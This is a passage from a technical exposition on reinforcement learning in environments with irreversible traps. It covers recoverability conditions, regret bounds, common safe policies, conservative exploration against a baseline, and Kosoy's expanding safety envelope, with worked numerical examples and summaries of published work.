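The agent always has a working hypothesis about which environment it is in. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until its average reward is close to what the hypothesis predicts. Then it tests a rival, an environment with a higher predicted long-run average, by acting as if it were in that environment. A test that starts at step k can run until step 3k unless the rewards fall too far below the rival's predicted average. If they do, the agent goes back to its working hypothesis and tries again later. Each test has a minimum length, which increases slowly, and the agent starts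 a test only when this minimum is a negligible fraction of the steps it has taken so far.

Suppose the best achievable average reward is 0.5 per step under the working hypothesis and 0.8 under the rival, and a test starts at step 1,000. If the agent then earns about 0.8 per step until step 3,000, its total is about 500 + 1,600 = 2,100, an average of 0.7. No policy could keep reaching such an average if the working hypothesis were true, so repeated successes refute it. Repeated failures refute the rival, because if the rival were true, value-stability would let its best policy catch up after any history. The agent therefore eventually discards one of the two and takes the next environment on its list.

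In a random environment, a single history rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. The agent divides the probability of the history under the hypothesis by a weighted average of its probabilities under all the environments in the class. This ratio tends to zero for a hypothesis that the evidence refutes in the long run, but with probability 1 it stays above some positive number for the true environment. The agent discards hypotheses whose ratio is below a threshold, and halves the threshold each time it has to give up its working hypothesis. An agent that discards the true environment early on will therefore return to it once the threshold is low enough.

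The agent does not need to test hypotheses that predict a lower optimum than its working hypothesis does. If the true environment's optimum is lower, the agent will receive less reward than predicted, which refutes the working hypothesis. If it receives the predicted rewards, it is already doing well enough.

Even when the working hypothesis is true, the agent may have infinitely many rival hypotheses left to test. If recovery is fast, the agent can catch up after a failed test having lost only a small amount of reward compared with the number of steps it has taken, so its average reward still tends to the optimum.

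### When the way back is as long as the way out

Ryabko and Hutter illustrate slow recovery with an endless row of slot machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent starts at machine 0. It can pull the current machine, move up by one, or move down. Moving earns nothing.

If moving down takes the agent straight back to machine 0, the environment is value-stable whatever rewards the machines give. The best policy may have to keep climbing to reach better machines, but it can climb so slowly that at step t it is no higher than machine √t. An agent that has wasted k steps therefore needs only about √k moves to catch up.

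If each move down covers only one machine, the environment is still recoverable but may not be value-stable. Suppose machine 0 always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that has climbed for k steps needs k more to get back. If it earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps, climbs for 1,000 and returns, its average reward at step 3,000 is 1/3. It can then bring the average as close to 1 as it likes by staying at machine 0 long enough. But if it keeps making excursions that take up the same fraction of its total time so far, each one lowers the average again.

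Even when recovery is slow, Theorem 4 shows that every countable class of recoverable environments has a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the highest attainable upper limit infinitely often. The policy goes through the environments one after another and returns to each infinitely often. Each time, it follows the best policy for that environment until its average is close to the promised level or the probability ratio gives evidence against that environment. Between the times when it is close, the average may fall a long way, and regret is measured at the horizon, when the average may be low. An agent that knows its horizon, however, can keep its excursions short. In the row of machines, climbing for √T steps and coming back adds only 2√T to the regret.

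### Recovering the long-run average is not always enough

Value-stability guarantees a good long-run average reward, but this does not always imply sublinear regret. In another version of the two-button problem, the wrong button leads to a reward of 1/2 per step forever. After pressing the right button, the agent can wait for any number of steps at a reward of 0. If it stops waiting after n steps, it receives 1 per step for the next n² steps and 1/2 per step from then on.

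In both environments, the best attainable long-run average is 1/2 after any history, so neither button is a trap. Both environments are value-stable, and a policy that stops waiting after one step is self-optimizing. But over a horizon of T, an agent that knew the right button would wait for about √T steps and earn nearly T in total, whereas the total after the wrong button is T/2. An agent that doesn't know the right button has to press one before it can tell the environments apart, so its regrets in the two environments add up to at least about T/2, and the pair is unlearnable. The example needs infinitely many states because the state has to record how long the agent has waited.

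*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses a different definition of recoverability, which does lead to sublinear regret. Let V*(h_t) be the discounted value of the best continuation after the history h_t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let π* be the best discounted policy for the environment. The environment satisfies the assumption if

sup over π of |E under π* [V*(h_t)] − E under π [V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

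One agent follows π* up to step t, while another follows any policy. Both act optimally from then on, and the difference between the rewards they can expect must shrink to zero as t grows. The example with the waiting button fails this test because an agent still waiting at a late step t can expect nearly 1 per step, whereas an agent following π* has long been earning 1/2.

Leike and his co-authors prove that a policy has sublinear regret if the environment satisfies the assumption and the expected gap between the policy's value and that of the best continuation tends to zero. When the gap is small, the agent does nearly as well as it can from its current position. Recoverability ensures that this position is nearly as good as if the agent had acted well from the start. Thompson sampling makes the gap tend to zero in every countable class, so it has sublinear regret in every environment of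 the class that satisfies the assumption. The theorem gives no rate.

The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its time on exploration.

Ordinary geometric discounting, with weights γ^t, meets these conditions but makes the recoverability assumption very strong. Suppose a good state gives reward 1 per step, a bad state gives 0, and the agent can leave the bad state in one step. An agent in the bad state is still worse off by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that difference is 0.01 at both step 10 and step one million. Because the difference never vanishes, the environment fails the assumption. An environment would satisfy it only if the agent could recover faster and faster over time.

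With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows, so losing a single step removes only about 1/(2√t) of the remaining value, which is 0.005 at step 10,000 and 0.0005 at step one million. With these weights, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states satisfies the assumption, even if the agent only partly observes the states.

Without recoverability, discounting can cause linear regret even in an agent that knows its environment perfectly. With γ = 0.5, for example, an agent chooses a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards over a reward of 0.4 at every step, so its regret over T steps is 0.4T − 1.

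In *Online learning with dynamics*, Bhatia and Sridharan use a comparable condition for learners that face an adversary. They bound regret by the complexity of the policy set plus a term called dynamic stability, which measures the difference between the learner's loss at each step and the loss it would have had if it had followed its current policy from the beginning. If the sum of these differences grows more slowly than the number of steps, past choices have little lasting effect. Bhatia and Sridharan also prove that both terms are needed for a large class of problems. The learner knows the rule by which the state changes, but the adversary supplies one of the rule's inputs at each step, so the learner may not know in advance what its choice will do.

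### Learnable classes in which mistakes are permanent

Recoverability is not necessary for learnability. The original two-button environment X is not recoverable, since an agent that presses B never earns anything again. But the class that contains only X is learnable, because the agent can press A. The pair of environments with the lamp is also learnable, though each contains a trap. Ryabko and Hutter likewise mention countable classes that are not value-stable but still have a self-optimizing policy.

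This is because recoverability is a property of a single environment and must hold after every possible history, including those no sensible agent would bring about. If the agent can identify its environment without going near the traps, their permanence makes no difference.

Ryabko and Hutter do have a result for unforgiving environments, but it sets a lower goal. They define the worst-case optimal value of an environment ν as

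W*(ν) = inf over possible histories h of the best long-run average attainable after h.

W*(ν) is the average reward that the agent can still secure in environment ν however badly it has acted. Theorem 6 concerns countable classes of environments in which recovery to this level is fast, in the same sense as in value-stability. For each such class, a single policy achieves a long-run average reward of at least W*(ν) in every environment ν of the class, with probability 1. If recovery may be slow, a second part of the theorem guarantees only that the upper limit of the average is at least the corresponding worst-case value. The proofs follow those of Theorems 3 and 4, except that the agent updates the attainable values after every step.

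The guarantee is weaker when the worst trap is worse. If the wrong button leads to a permanent reward of 0.9, the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.9. If it leads to a region with many slot machines, the best of which gives 0.9, the agent will still learn to get 0.9 there. In the original two-button problem, W* is 0 in both environments, so every policy meets the goal.

The theorem also doesn't cover environments where chance decides the long-run average, such as the one where a fair coin determines which button is good. Ryabko and Hutter consider only averages that a policy can attain with certainty, and suggest studying expected values in future work. The guarantee also takes no account of what the agent knows about the traps. W* is still 0 for an agent that knows it is in X, even though the agent can earn 1 at every step by pressing A.

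## When does a safe policy shared by all hypotheses make a class learnable?

An agent that knows one harmless way to behave can stick to that behavior while it learns where the traps are. In the lamp example, the agent watches before it presses a button, and watching does no lasting harm whichever button is good. This works for many other classes, as long as the behavior is harmless under every hypothesis and gives the agent the evidence it needs.

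### What the hypotheses have to share

Consider environments with finitely many states, and let g_μ(s) be the best attainable long-run average reward from state s in environment μ. A policy σ is a common safe policy for n steps if, in every environment μ of the class,

E[g_μ(state after n steps of σ)] = g_μ(starting state).

No policy can raise g_μ on average, so the equation means that every action σ takes during those n steps is safe. Each environment has its own safe policy, but the definition requires a single policy that is safe in all of them. The original two-button problem has no such policy even for one step, because A is a trap in Y and B is a trap in X. The three-button problem has none either, because each button is a trap in one of the three environments.

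A safe policy shared by all hypotheses may earn very little reward. For example, if the agent can wait before pressing, at a reward of 0 per step, then waiting is safe for any number of steps because heaven is still available afterwards.

Often a policy is safe only for a limited time. If an agent goes to hell automatically after 60 steps without pressing a button, it can see at most 60 flashes of the lamp. The agent's risk of a wrong press then cannot fall to zero, just as when the lamp went out after 20 flashes, so the pair is unlearnable. With noisy evidence, the safe period must be able to grow with the horizon.

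### Safety without information

Without the lamp, the agent can still wait safely for as long as it likes, but it learns nothing by doing so. If it waits for w steps and then presses a button, its regret is w if the button is right and T if it is wrong. Since the probability of pressing A is the same in X and Y, the expected regrets in the two environments add up to T + w, compared with T if the agent presses at once. The class therefore remains unlearnable.

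If the panel also has a label naming the good button, and the agent can read it in one step, the regret is 1 in either environment. Reading and waiting are equally safe, and neither earns any reward. The class is learnable because reading the label, a policy that is safe in both environments, produces different observations in X and Y.

The same difficulty arises for agents that learn only from records of someone else's behavior. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that methods for improving on a reliable policy using only data from that policy implicitly require that policy to explore enough. For example, records of an agent that always waited would not help a learner choose which button to press.

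### Explore, then commit

A finite class of environments with finitely many states is learnable if, for each horizon T, there are a policy σ, a number of steps n and a rule for choosing how to continue, such that in every environment of the class:

1. σ takes only safe actions for n steps.
2. n/T tends to zero as T grows.
3. The probability δ that the rule chooses an unsuitable continuation tends to zero as T grows.

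A continuation is suitable for μ if, starting wherever σ leaves the agent, it loses at most e steps' worth of reward compared with the best continuation in μ, where e/T also tends to zero. The best policy for μ has e = 0. The agent does not need to distinguish hypotheses that share a suitable continuation. For example, if a third environment X′ is the same as X except that heaven gives a reward of 0.9, the agent should press A in both, so it has no reason to find out which one it is in.

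The proof adds up the losses from exploring and from committing. In an environment with finitely many states, the best total reward over m steps from state s differs from m·g_μ(s) by at most a constant c that does not depend on m. Let g be the value of g_μ at the start. The best policy for the whole horizon earns at most Tg + c. After n safe steps the expected value of g_μ is still g, so the best continuation earns on average at least (T − n)g − c. Exploring therefore loses at most ng + 2c, which is at most n + 2c because rewards never exceed 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then chooses a suitable continuation and loses at most e more. Otherwise it loses at most T. Hence

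Reg_T ≤ n + 2c + e + δT,

and each term on the right, divided by T, tends to zero.

The constant c accounts for the reward lost while the agent gets back from wherever exploration has left it. With infinitely many states, there may be no such constant. In the earlier example where the right button let the agent wait for a larger reward, pressing A was both safe and informative, yet the pair was unlearnable. For such environments, we must require directly that exploration loses little reward compared with T.

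A countable class is also learnable if all its finite subsets satisfy the condition.

### How long the agent has to watch

When the lamp shows the right letter with probability 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most e^(−n/50) that the majority of n flashes is wrong. To make this at most 1 in 10,000, the agent needs n = 50 ln 10,000, or 461 observations. With a horizon of 100,000 steps, it loses 461 steps by waiting and, on average, at most 100,000/10,000 = 10 more through the risk of a wrong press, for a total of at most 471 steps, or about 0.5 per cent of the horizon.

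The agent can do slightly better by accepting more risk. Each further flash takes one step, so it is worth waiting for only if it reduces the expected loss from a wrong press by more than one step. According to the bound, this stops being true after about 380 flashes, when the probability of error is 1 in 2,000 and the total loss is about 430 steps. An agent with a lifetime of only 1,000 steps should stop after about 150 flashes and accept a risk of error of up to 5 per cent. Its total loss could then be as much as 20 per cent of its lifetime, even though waiting does no lasting harm.

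The agent needs many more observations when each one provides weaker evidence. If the lamp's probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the agent would need 46,052 flashes by the same calculation, nearly half of a life of 100,000 steps. Adding hypotheses increases the number of observations much less. Suppose there are N hypotheses, the observations are independent, and each pair of hypotheses is as easy to distinguish as the two lamps. If the agent chooses the hypothesis that makes its observations most probable, its chance of error is at most (N − 1)(0.96)^(n/2) after n observations. By this bound, the agent needs 452 observations for two hypotheses and 677 for a hundred.

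Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for agents that have to reach a goal. Their agent knows the states and actions but not which of two sets of transition probabilities is correct. They give the example of a medical treatment that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance, so it has to adapt to how the patient responds.

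The safe place to explore in their model is a set of states and actions within which the agent can move between any two states, and which it never leaves by accident, under either hypothesis. If some action in this set has different transition probabilities under the two hypotheses, the agent repeats it and counts the results. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities of one particular result. After

K = 2 ln(1/ε)/(d₂ − d₁)²

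trials, the agent guesses the environment and follows the best policy for it. Its probability of reaching the goal is then at least 1 − ε times the best possible, whichever environment it is in. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and an error of 1 in 10,000, K is again 461.

This result doesn't penalise the agent for time spent exploring, but Raskin and Sankur also estimate that time. Its expected value is proportional to the number of trials multiplied by the time the agent needs to return to the state where it can make the next one. For example, if the lamp were visible on only one step in 20, 461 flashes would take 9,220 steps, or 9 per cent of a lifetime of 100,000 steps.

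If no action in the set distinguishes the hypotheses, the agent learns nothing there. It can stay forever or leave through one of the exits, but it has to choose without knowing which environment it is in.

An agent can also learn which environment it is in when an event does not happen. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives an example in which the agent can move back and forth between two states forever in one environment but not in the other. After enough crossings, the agent can conclude that it is in the first environment with an arbitrarily small chance of error. If each crossing in the second environment had a 10 per cent chance of ejecting the agent, the probability of 88 crossings without an ejection would be below 1 in 10,000. Exploring this way is safe only if ejection does no lasting harm.

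Raskin and Sankur also distinguish goals that one policy can reach with probability 1 in both environments from goals for which the agent needs a different policy for each permitted error ε. The lamp example has a goal of the second kind, so it has a family of policies that learns the class but no self-optimizing policy. For two environments, they give polynomial-time algorithms for deciding whether a goal is of the first kind and whether it is of the second.

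### The condition is nearly empty as it stands

Vanessa Kosoy has pointed out that the sufficient condition restricts very little if we turn it into a general assumption about the world, namely that some base policy does not fall into traps. For any learnable class, we can take the learning algorithm itself as the base policy. The set of all environments in which that policy avoids traps then includes the whole original class.

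We can only require the common policy to be approximately safe, because even a good learning algorithm may take a harmful action with small probability. Suppose the policies π_T learn a class, and let the agent follow π_T for the first n steps and then continue as well as possible. Its loss cannot exceed the regret of π_T, because it could have continued with π_T. So in every environment of the class, following π_T for the first n steps loses an amount that is small compared with T, whatever n is. Every learnable class therefore has a common policy that is approximately safe, but finding it this way requires having already solved the learning problem.

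Kosoy suggests that the assumption becomes more interesting if we restrict the base policy, for example by limiting its computational complexity. She offers this as a research direction and doesn't derive a theorem from it. An example shows why the restriction might help. Suppose a panel displays the product of two large primes, and the agent goes to hell unless it enters the factors at the first step. There is one environment for each such product. The class is learnable because regret doesn't depend on computing time, so the agent can simply factor the number. However, if factoring large numbers is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no fast base policy is safe in every environment in the class. Requiring a fast base policy would exclude this class but still leave a more powerful learner room to improve on the base policy.

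The restriction concerns only safety, so a simple base policy may still be uninformative. For example, the two-button problem without the lamp is unlearnable, even though waiting is safe in both of its environments and requires almost no computation.

The condition is also useful when the base policy doesn't come from solving the learning problem. If an agent has good reason to believe that a policy is safe in the true environment, it can discard every hypothesis under which that policy falls into a trap. In the original two-button problem, knowing that pressing A is safe would rule out Y and leave only X.

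### Starting from a policy known to work

Much reinforcement learning research assumes that the agent has such a baseline policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) assumes a baseline whose actions the agent can always take without risk, and observes that most industrial settings already have a production system that can serve as one. The paper calls a learner safe if the learner's regret never exceeds the baseline's.

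Matching the baseline's rewards protects an agent from traps only to the extent that the baseline is good. If the baseline is to wait at a reward of 0, an agent that presses the wrong button and spends the rest of its life in hell still earns no less than the baseline.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent's expected total reward at every step to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by then. By following the baseline, the agent builds up a margin that it can use for exploration. If the baseline earns 0.5 per step and α is 0.1, each step with the baseline adds 0.05 to the margin. An exploratory step that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so it takes nine baseline steps to make up for one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023)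 reports that most work in this area relies on such a margin. It instead requires the expected reward in every episode to be close to the baseline's, so that good early episodes cannot make up for bad later ones.

No margin is large enough to cover the losses from a trap. In the example, an agent that has followed the baseline for 9,000 steps has a margin of 450. If it then falls into a trap where it earns nothing, the margin is gone after 1,000 steps and the agent violates the constraint from then on. Garcelon and colleagues recognize that an action may look safe for one step but lead to states where the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint. They rule this out by assuming that the process is ergodic, by which they mean that under every policy the agent eventually gets from any state to any other.

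Their algorithm, CUCRL2, extends UCRL2. It computes UCRL2's optimistic policy and then makes a pessimistic estimate of what that policy and all earlier ones have earned or will earn. If this estimate satisfies the constraint, the agent follows the optimistic policy, and otherwise it follows the baseline. The regret is of order √T, as for UCRL2, but the bound depends on the longest expected time that any policy, however bad, takes to get from one state to another. In a simulated inventory problem, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, whereas UCRL2 often did when α was small. UCRL2 needs only a communicating process, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration requires the stronger assumption.

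Other work separates safety from reward by assigning each action a cost and limiting the expected total. *DOPE* (2021) assumes a known baseline whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, which allows some experimentation. If the limit is 3, the baseline costs 2 and no policy can cost more than 10 in an episode, the agent can follow an untested policy in one episode out of eight, chosen at random, and its expected cost is at most 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 10 = 3. This is reasonable when the costs are moderate and each episode starts afresh, but if a cost of 10 represented permanent ruin, the rule would permit a one-in-eight chance of it.

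*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption closest to a common safe policy. The agent starts with a set of plausible models of its environment and a cautious policy that keeps the expected cost within a limit under all of them. Before each action, the agent adds the costs it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of what it will incur if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. With a limit of 10 and costs so far of 4, it would take an action with an estimate of 5 and reject one with an estimate of 7. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode.

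The cautious policy does not have to be informative, because the agent can visit states that this policy would avoid, as long as the policy could still take over from there within the limit. The agent can go further as its model improves. It plans these excursions in a simulation that ends whenever it would have to fall back on the cautious policy, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to prefer routes on which it earns more and doesn't need to fall back.

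Wendl and colleagues also bound the total regret over all episodes, assuming that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's state and actions and that the noise is Gaussian. The agent starts each episode in a new state, so it gets another chance to explore even if it spent most of the last episode following the cautious policy. Without resets, an agent that switched to the cautious policy might never again reach the states where it had more to learn. It could then stay within the cost limit forever while its regret grew linearly.

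## When do advance signs of danger make a class learnable?

In the lamp example, the agent can learn all it needs from one safe place and then commit itself once. Larger environments may have dangers in many places, and the agent may be able to get evidence about a distant danger only from somewhere it cannot yet safely go. It can still learn safely if each thing it learns shows that some further actions are safe.

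The advance-sign condition requires that, if an action is a trap under some remaining hypothesis, the agent can safely find out whether it is a trap before having to choose it. If the evidence is noisy, the same limits on error and exploration time apply as when the agent explores and then commits. A policy that explores in this way takes only safe actions in every environment, apart from the small chance of error. It is therefore almost a common safe policy, but the agent works it out while exploring and doesn't need to be given it at the start.

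Vanessa Kosoy argues that assuming that, in our world, we will know enough to avoid a danger by the time we face it may amount to no more than assuming learnability, though she finds the assumption tempting. She also objects that it is an assumption about the whole set of hypotheses, not about any single environment. The condition becomes useful only once we specify what the warning signs are and why the agent can rely on them.

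### Signs the agent can read and signs it must learn to read

Suppose a red light shines above one of the two buttons. If red marks the bad button in every environment of the class, the agent knows in advance what the light means, so it presses the other button and has no regret.

Suppose the class also includes the environments in which red marks the good button. When the agent sees the light above A, two hypotheses remain. A leads to hell under one and to heaven under the other. The light is perfectly reliable in each environment, but the agent doesn't know whether red marks the good button or the bad one, so its worst-case loss is still at least 1/2 per step.

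A practice panel solves this problem. It has the same lights, but a wrong press on it loses only one step's reward. The agent presses the practice button under the red light, learns the code, and then uses it on the real panel. This works because the two panels share a code in every environment in the class. If the class also contains environments where the codes differ, the agent learns nothing about the real panel from practice, and the class is again unlearnable. An agent can learn what a sign means only if it already knows how some harmless experience relates to the dangerous case.

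### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has proposed a procedure for exploring in stages, which she calls the expanding safety envelope. It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Each hypothesis μ comes with a set F_μ of pairs (s, a), where s is a state and a an action, which meets two requirements:

- Every action in F_μ is safe under μ in the state it is paired with.
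- For every state, F_μ contains an action that is Blackwell-optimal under μ, which means that it is best for all discount factors close enough to 1.

The second requirement ensures that an agent that knew μ could act optimally using only actions in F_μ. F_μ may contain all safe actions or only some of them.

An action is permitted if it belongs to F_μ for every remaining hypothesis μ. The agent then proceeds as follows:

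1. It chooses at random among the permitted actions. After a while it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and it tries each permitted action there many times.
2. It learns the transition probabilities for these actions and discards every hypothesis that gives different ones.
3. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be permitted. The agent returns to the first step with the larger set.

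The procedure ends when a round produces nothing new. By then the agent has either found enough permitted actions for an optimal policy or reached a dead end. If the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, it "explodes", in Kosoy's word, and the procedure fails.

### An example with four states

Three patches of ground lie in a row and give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per step. The fourth state is a pit that gives nothing and has no exit. The agent starts on patch 1. It can wait on any patch, and it can go back from patch 2 to patch 1. There are three hypotheses about what happens when it goes forward:

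- Under P, the step from patch 1 leads into the pit.
- Under Q, the step from patch 1 leads to patch 2, but the step from patch 2 leads into the pit.
- Under R, both steps are harmless.

While the agent waits on patch 1 or 2, the ground trembles at each step with probability 0.6 if the way forward leads into the pit, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. (Kosoy's agent learns from transition probabilities. Tremors play the same part here and keep the number of states small.)

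Going forward from patch 1 is a trap under P, so at first the agent may only wait. As with the lamp, 461 steps are enough to tell whether P is true, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. If P is true, the agent stays on patch 1, which is the best it can do. Otherwise it discards P, and going forward is safe under both remaining hypotheses. The agent moves to patch 2, waits another 461 steps to distinguish Q from R, and then either stays or moves to patch 3. Over 100,000 steps, its regret is at most about 2 under P, 150 under Q and 610 under R.

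The agent could not have learned anything about the second step at the start, because the tremors that give information about it occur only on patch 2. The agent had to establish that the first step was safe before it could get to patch 2.

An agent that relied on optimism, as UCRL2 does, would do much worse. The most favorable hypothesis here is R, so the agent would walk forward at once and fall into the pit under both P and Q. Kosoy proposes instead that the agent be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss.

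In a variant where the procedure gets stuck, the ground on patch 2 trembles with probability 0.4 whatever lies ahead. The first round goes as before. But Q and R now produce the same observations while the agent stays on the first two patches, so the second round discards nothing. The agent remains on patch 2 with a reward of 0.5 per step. It faces the same problem as the agent outside the closed door, because staying loses 0.5 per step under R and going forward loses 0.5 per step under Q. The class is therefore unlearnable by any procedure.

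### Safe actions that remove the chance to learn

The envelope can also fail on a learnable class. Suppose the label naming the good button is in a hall, and the buttons are in a room that the agent can't leave and where it must press one at once. Entering the room is safe under X, because the agent can still press A, and safe under Y, because it can still press B. Entering is also the Blackwell-optimal action under both, since an agent that knew its environment would enter without reading the label. Both sets F must therefore contain this action. An agent that chooses at random between reading and entering has an even chance of entering first, and then no button is safe under both hypotheses.

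The class is learnable because the agent can read the label before it goes in. So the success of Kosoy's procedure is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The example also shows that checking whether an action is safe under each hypothesis separately isn't enough, because the action may preserve the best attainable reward in every environment and still deprive the agent of the evidence it needs to attain that reward.

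Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give a similar example. An agent can go to a place that certainly has a way home, but it considers two exits equally likely to be the right one. They conclude that a single way back must work with high probability given the agent's uncertainty, and that it isn't enough for each hypothesis to have its own way back.

They also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of sets of states and actions, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not if the agent repeats it forever. This objection doesn't apply to Kosoy's sets, since each action in F_μ has no expected long-run loss under μ and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. But the example with the hall shows that the order of actions can matter even among such actions.

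### What Kosoy has shown and what she conjectures

By the explore-then-commit bound, a finite class is learnable if the procedure finds an optimal policy under every hypothesis. Every round but the last discards at least one hypothesis, so N hypotheses need at most N rounds. If each round takes about n steps and the agent errs in it with probability at most δ, the agent explores for at most about Nn steps and errs overall with probability at most Nδ. Both Nn/T and Nδ tend to zero if n grows slowly with the horizon T.

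Checking whether a class is learnable is NP-hard in general, so a sufficient condition that a computer can check quickly would be valuable. Kosoy outlines an argument, but not a full proof, that one can check whether the agent will explode and where it can end up in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. In the first round, the sets of states in which the agent can settle don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets as states. In later rounds, one can treat the sets as if they didn't overlap, because an agent that reaches one state in a set can reach the rest.

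The rest is open or conjectural. Kosoy asks what regret bounds hold for classes on which the procedure succeeds. She also asks whether, when it fails on the whole class, one can find the most probable set of hypotheses on which it would succeed. She speculates that finding the most probable set is infeasible but finding one nearly as probable is feasible, and that the answer may depend on the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about how hard it is to approximate certain problems.

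Kosoy expects the idea to help even where there are no traps. Regret bounds like that of UCRL2 grow with the diameter, so the worst possible mistake in the environment determines the whole guarantee, even if the agent could easily avoid it. She proposes treating very bad but reversible mistakes as "quasi-traps" and exploring around them in the same way. She believes this would give much stronger bounds, but she has not derived them.

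### Inferring safety from similar states

The envelope can grow only if the hypotheses connect what happens in one place with what would happen in another. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that researchers usually treat the agent's uncertainty about different actions as independent to simplify the computation. But an agent with independent beliefs can learn about an action only by taking it, so it cannot find out in advance that the action is dangerous.

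In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the agent has a probability distribution over possible environments and a safety level δ. A policy is δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, would get home with probability at least δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. They plan with the average transition probabilities and subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about them.

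They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It could measure heights from a distance, and it knew which slopes it could climb. A steep slope was thus a sign whose meaning it knew beforehand. After 15,000 steps, the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, was as follows:

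| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The rover without a constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. At level 0.98, the cautious rover learned more than twice as much. But a fixed level below 1 isn't enough for learnability, since a 2 per cent chance of permanent ruin can lose 0.02 per step however long the horizon is. The level is also an average over the agent's beliefs, so a 0.98-safe policy can still lead to certain ruin in an environment that the agent gives a probability of 1 per cent.

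Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give a guarantee that covers the whole run. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), and the agent must never visit a state whose value is below a threshold h. The values change gradually, so that r differs by at most L·d(s, s′) between two states at distance d(s, s′), and the agent knows the constant L. If measurements show that r(s′) is at least l, then every state s with

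l − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

is safe. For example, let the threshold be 0 and let r change by at most 0.5 per metre. If the value is at least 2 where the agent stands, all states within 4 metres are safe.

The agent starts in a small set of states it knows are safe. It adds a state only if it can also reach that state from the current set and return through states it has already classified as safe. It then looks at the states where a good measurement could enlarge the set, and measures the safety value at the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is again the probability of failure), the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has found every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

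Turchetta and colleagues used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a steep hill and a crater for their test. After 525 rounds of measurement, the agent had explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. An agent that checked slopes but ignored whether it could get back quickly got stuck, and one that ignored slopes attempted an unsafe move. The experiment was less cautious than the theorem requires, because it used a smaller margin of error that aims at safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to the terrain.

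### Analogies and unknown dynamics

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. In its example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The agent starts with a list of analogies that gives, for each pair of actions, which outcomes correspond and how far their probabilities can differ. If a step on the low rope has the same effect as a step on the high one, that difference is zero, and everything the agent learns on the low rope holds for the high one.

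To show that an action is safe, the agent has to know every place it might lead to, including the unlikely ones. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that each possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, a known value. If τ is 0.05, for example, 180 trials of an analogous action bring the chance of missing any given outcome below 1 in 10,000. Without such a minimum, there could always be an outcome too rare to have appeared yet.

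They also have to assume that whenever a safe action lies just beyond the set the agent has explored, there is a way back from it on which every step closely resembles something the agent has already been able to try. This is a version of the advance-sign condition, and it fails on patch 2 in the variant with the uninformative tremors.

Under these assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never takes a dangerous action, and the number of steps on which it acts far from optimally is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/(1 − γ). In two simulated games, it never reached an unsafe state, while three standard algorithms given the same analogies reached between 83 and 5,016 on average.

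The theorem doesn't settle Kosoy's question about regret. Its bound on the number of poor steps grows faster than the effective lifetime 1/(1 − γ), so the bound alone allows an agent to act poorly for its whole life. Roderick and colleagues also use a lower standard of comparison, the best policy that can always return to the initial safe set, because they don't want the agent to get stuck somewhere safe but poor. Requiring a way back protects the agent from traps, but it also excludes good actions that are irreversible. In the lamp example, a policy that must be able to return never presses a button, because there is no way back from heaven either. It therefore loses 1 per step, while an agent using Kosoy's envelope learns which button is good and presses it.

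### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods relax some of these assumptions, but they still need a safe starting point and a known limit on how abruptly things can change.

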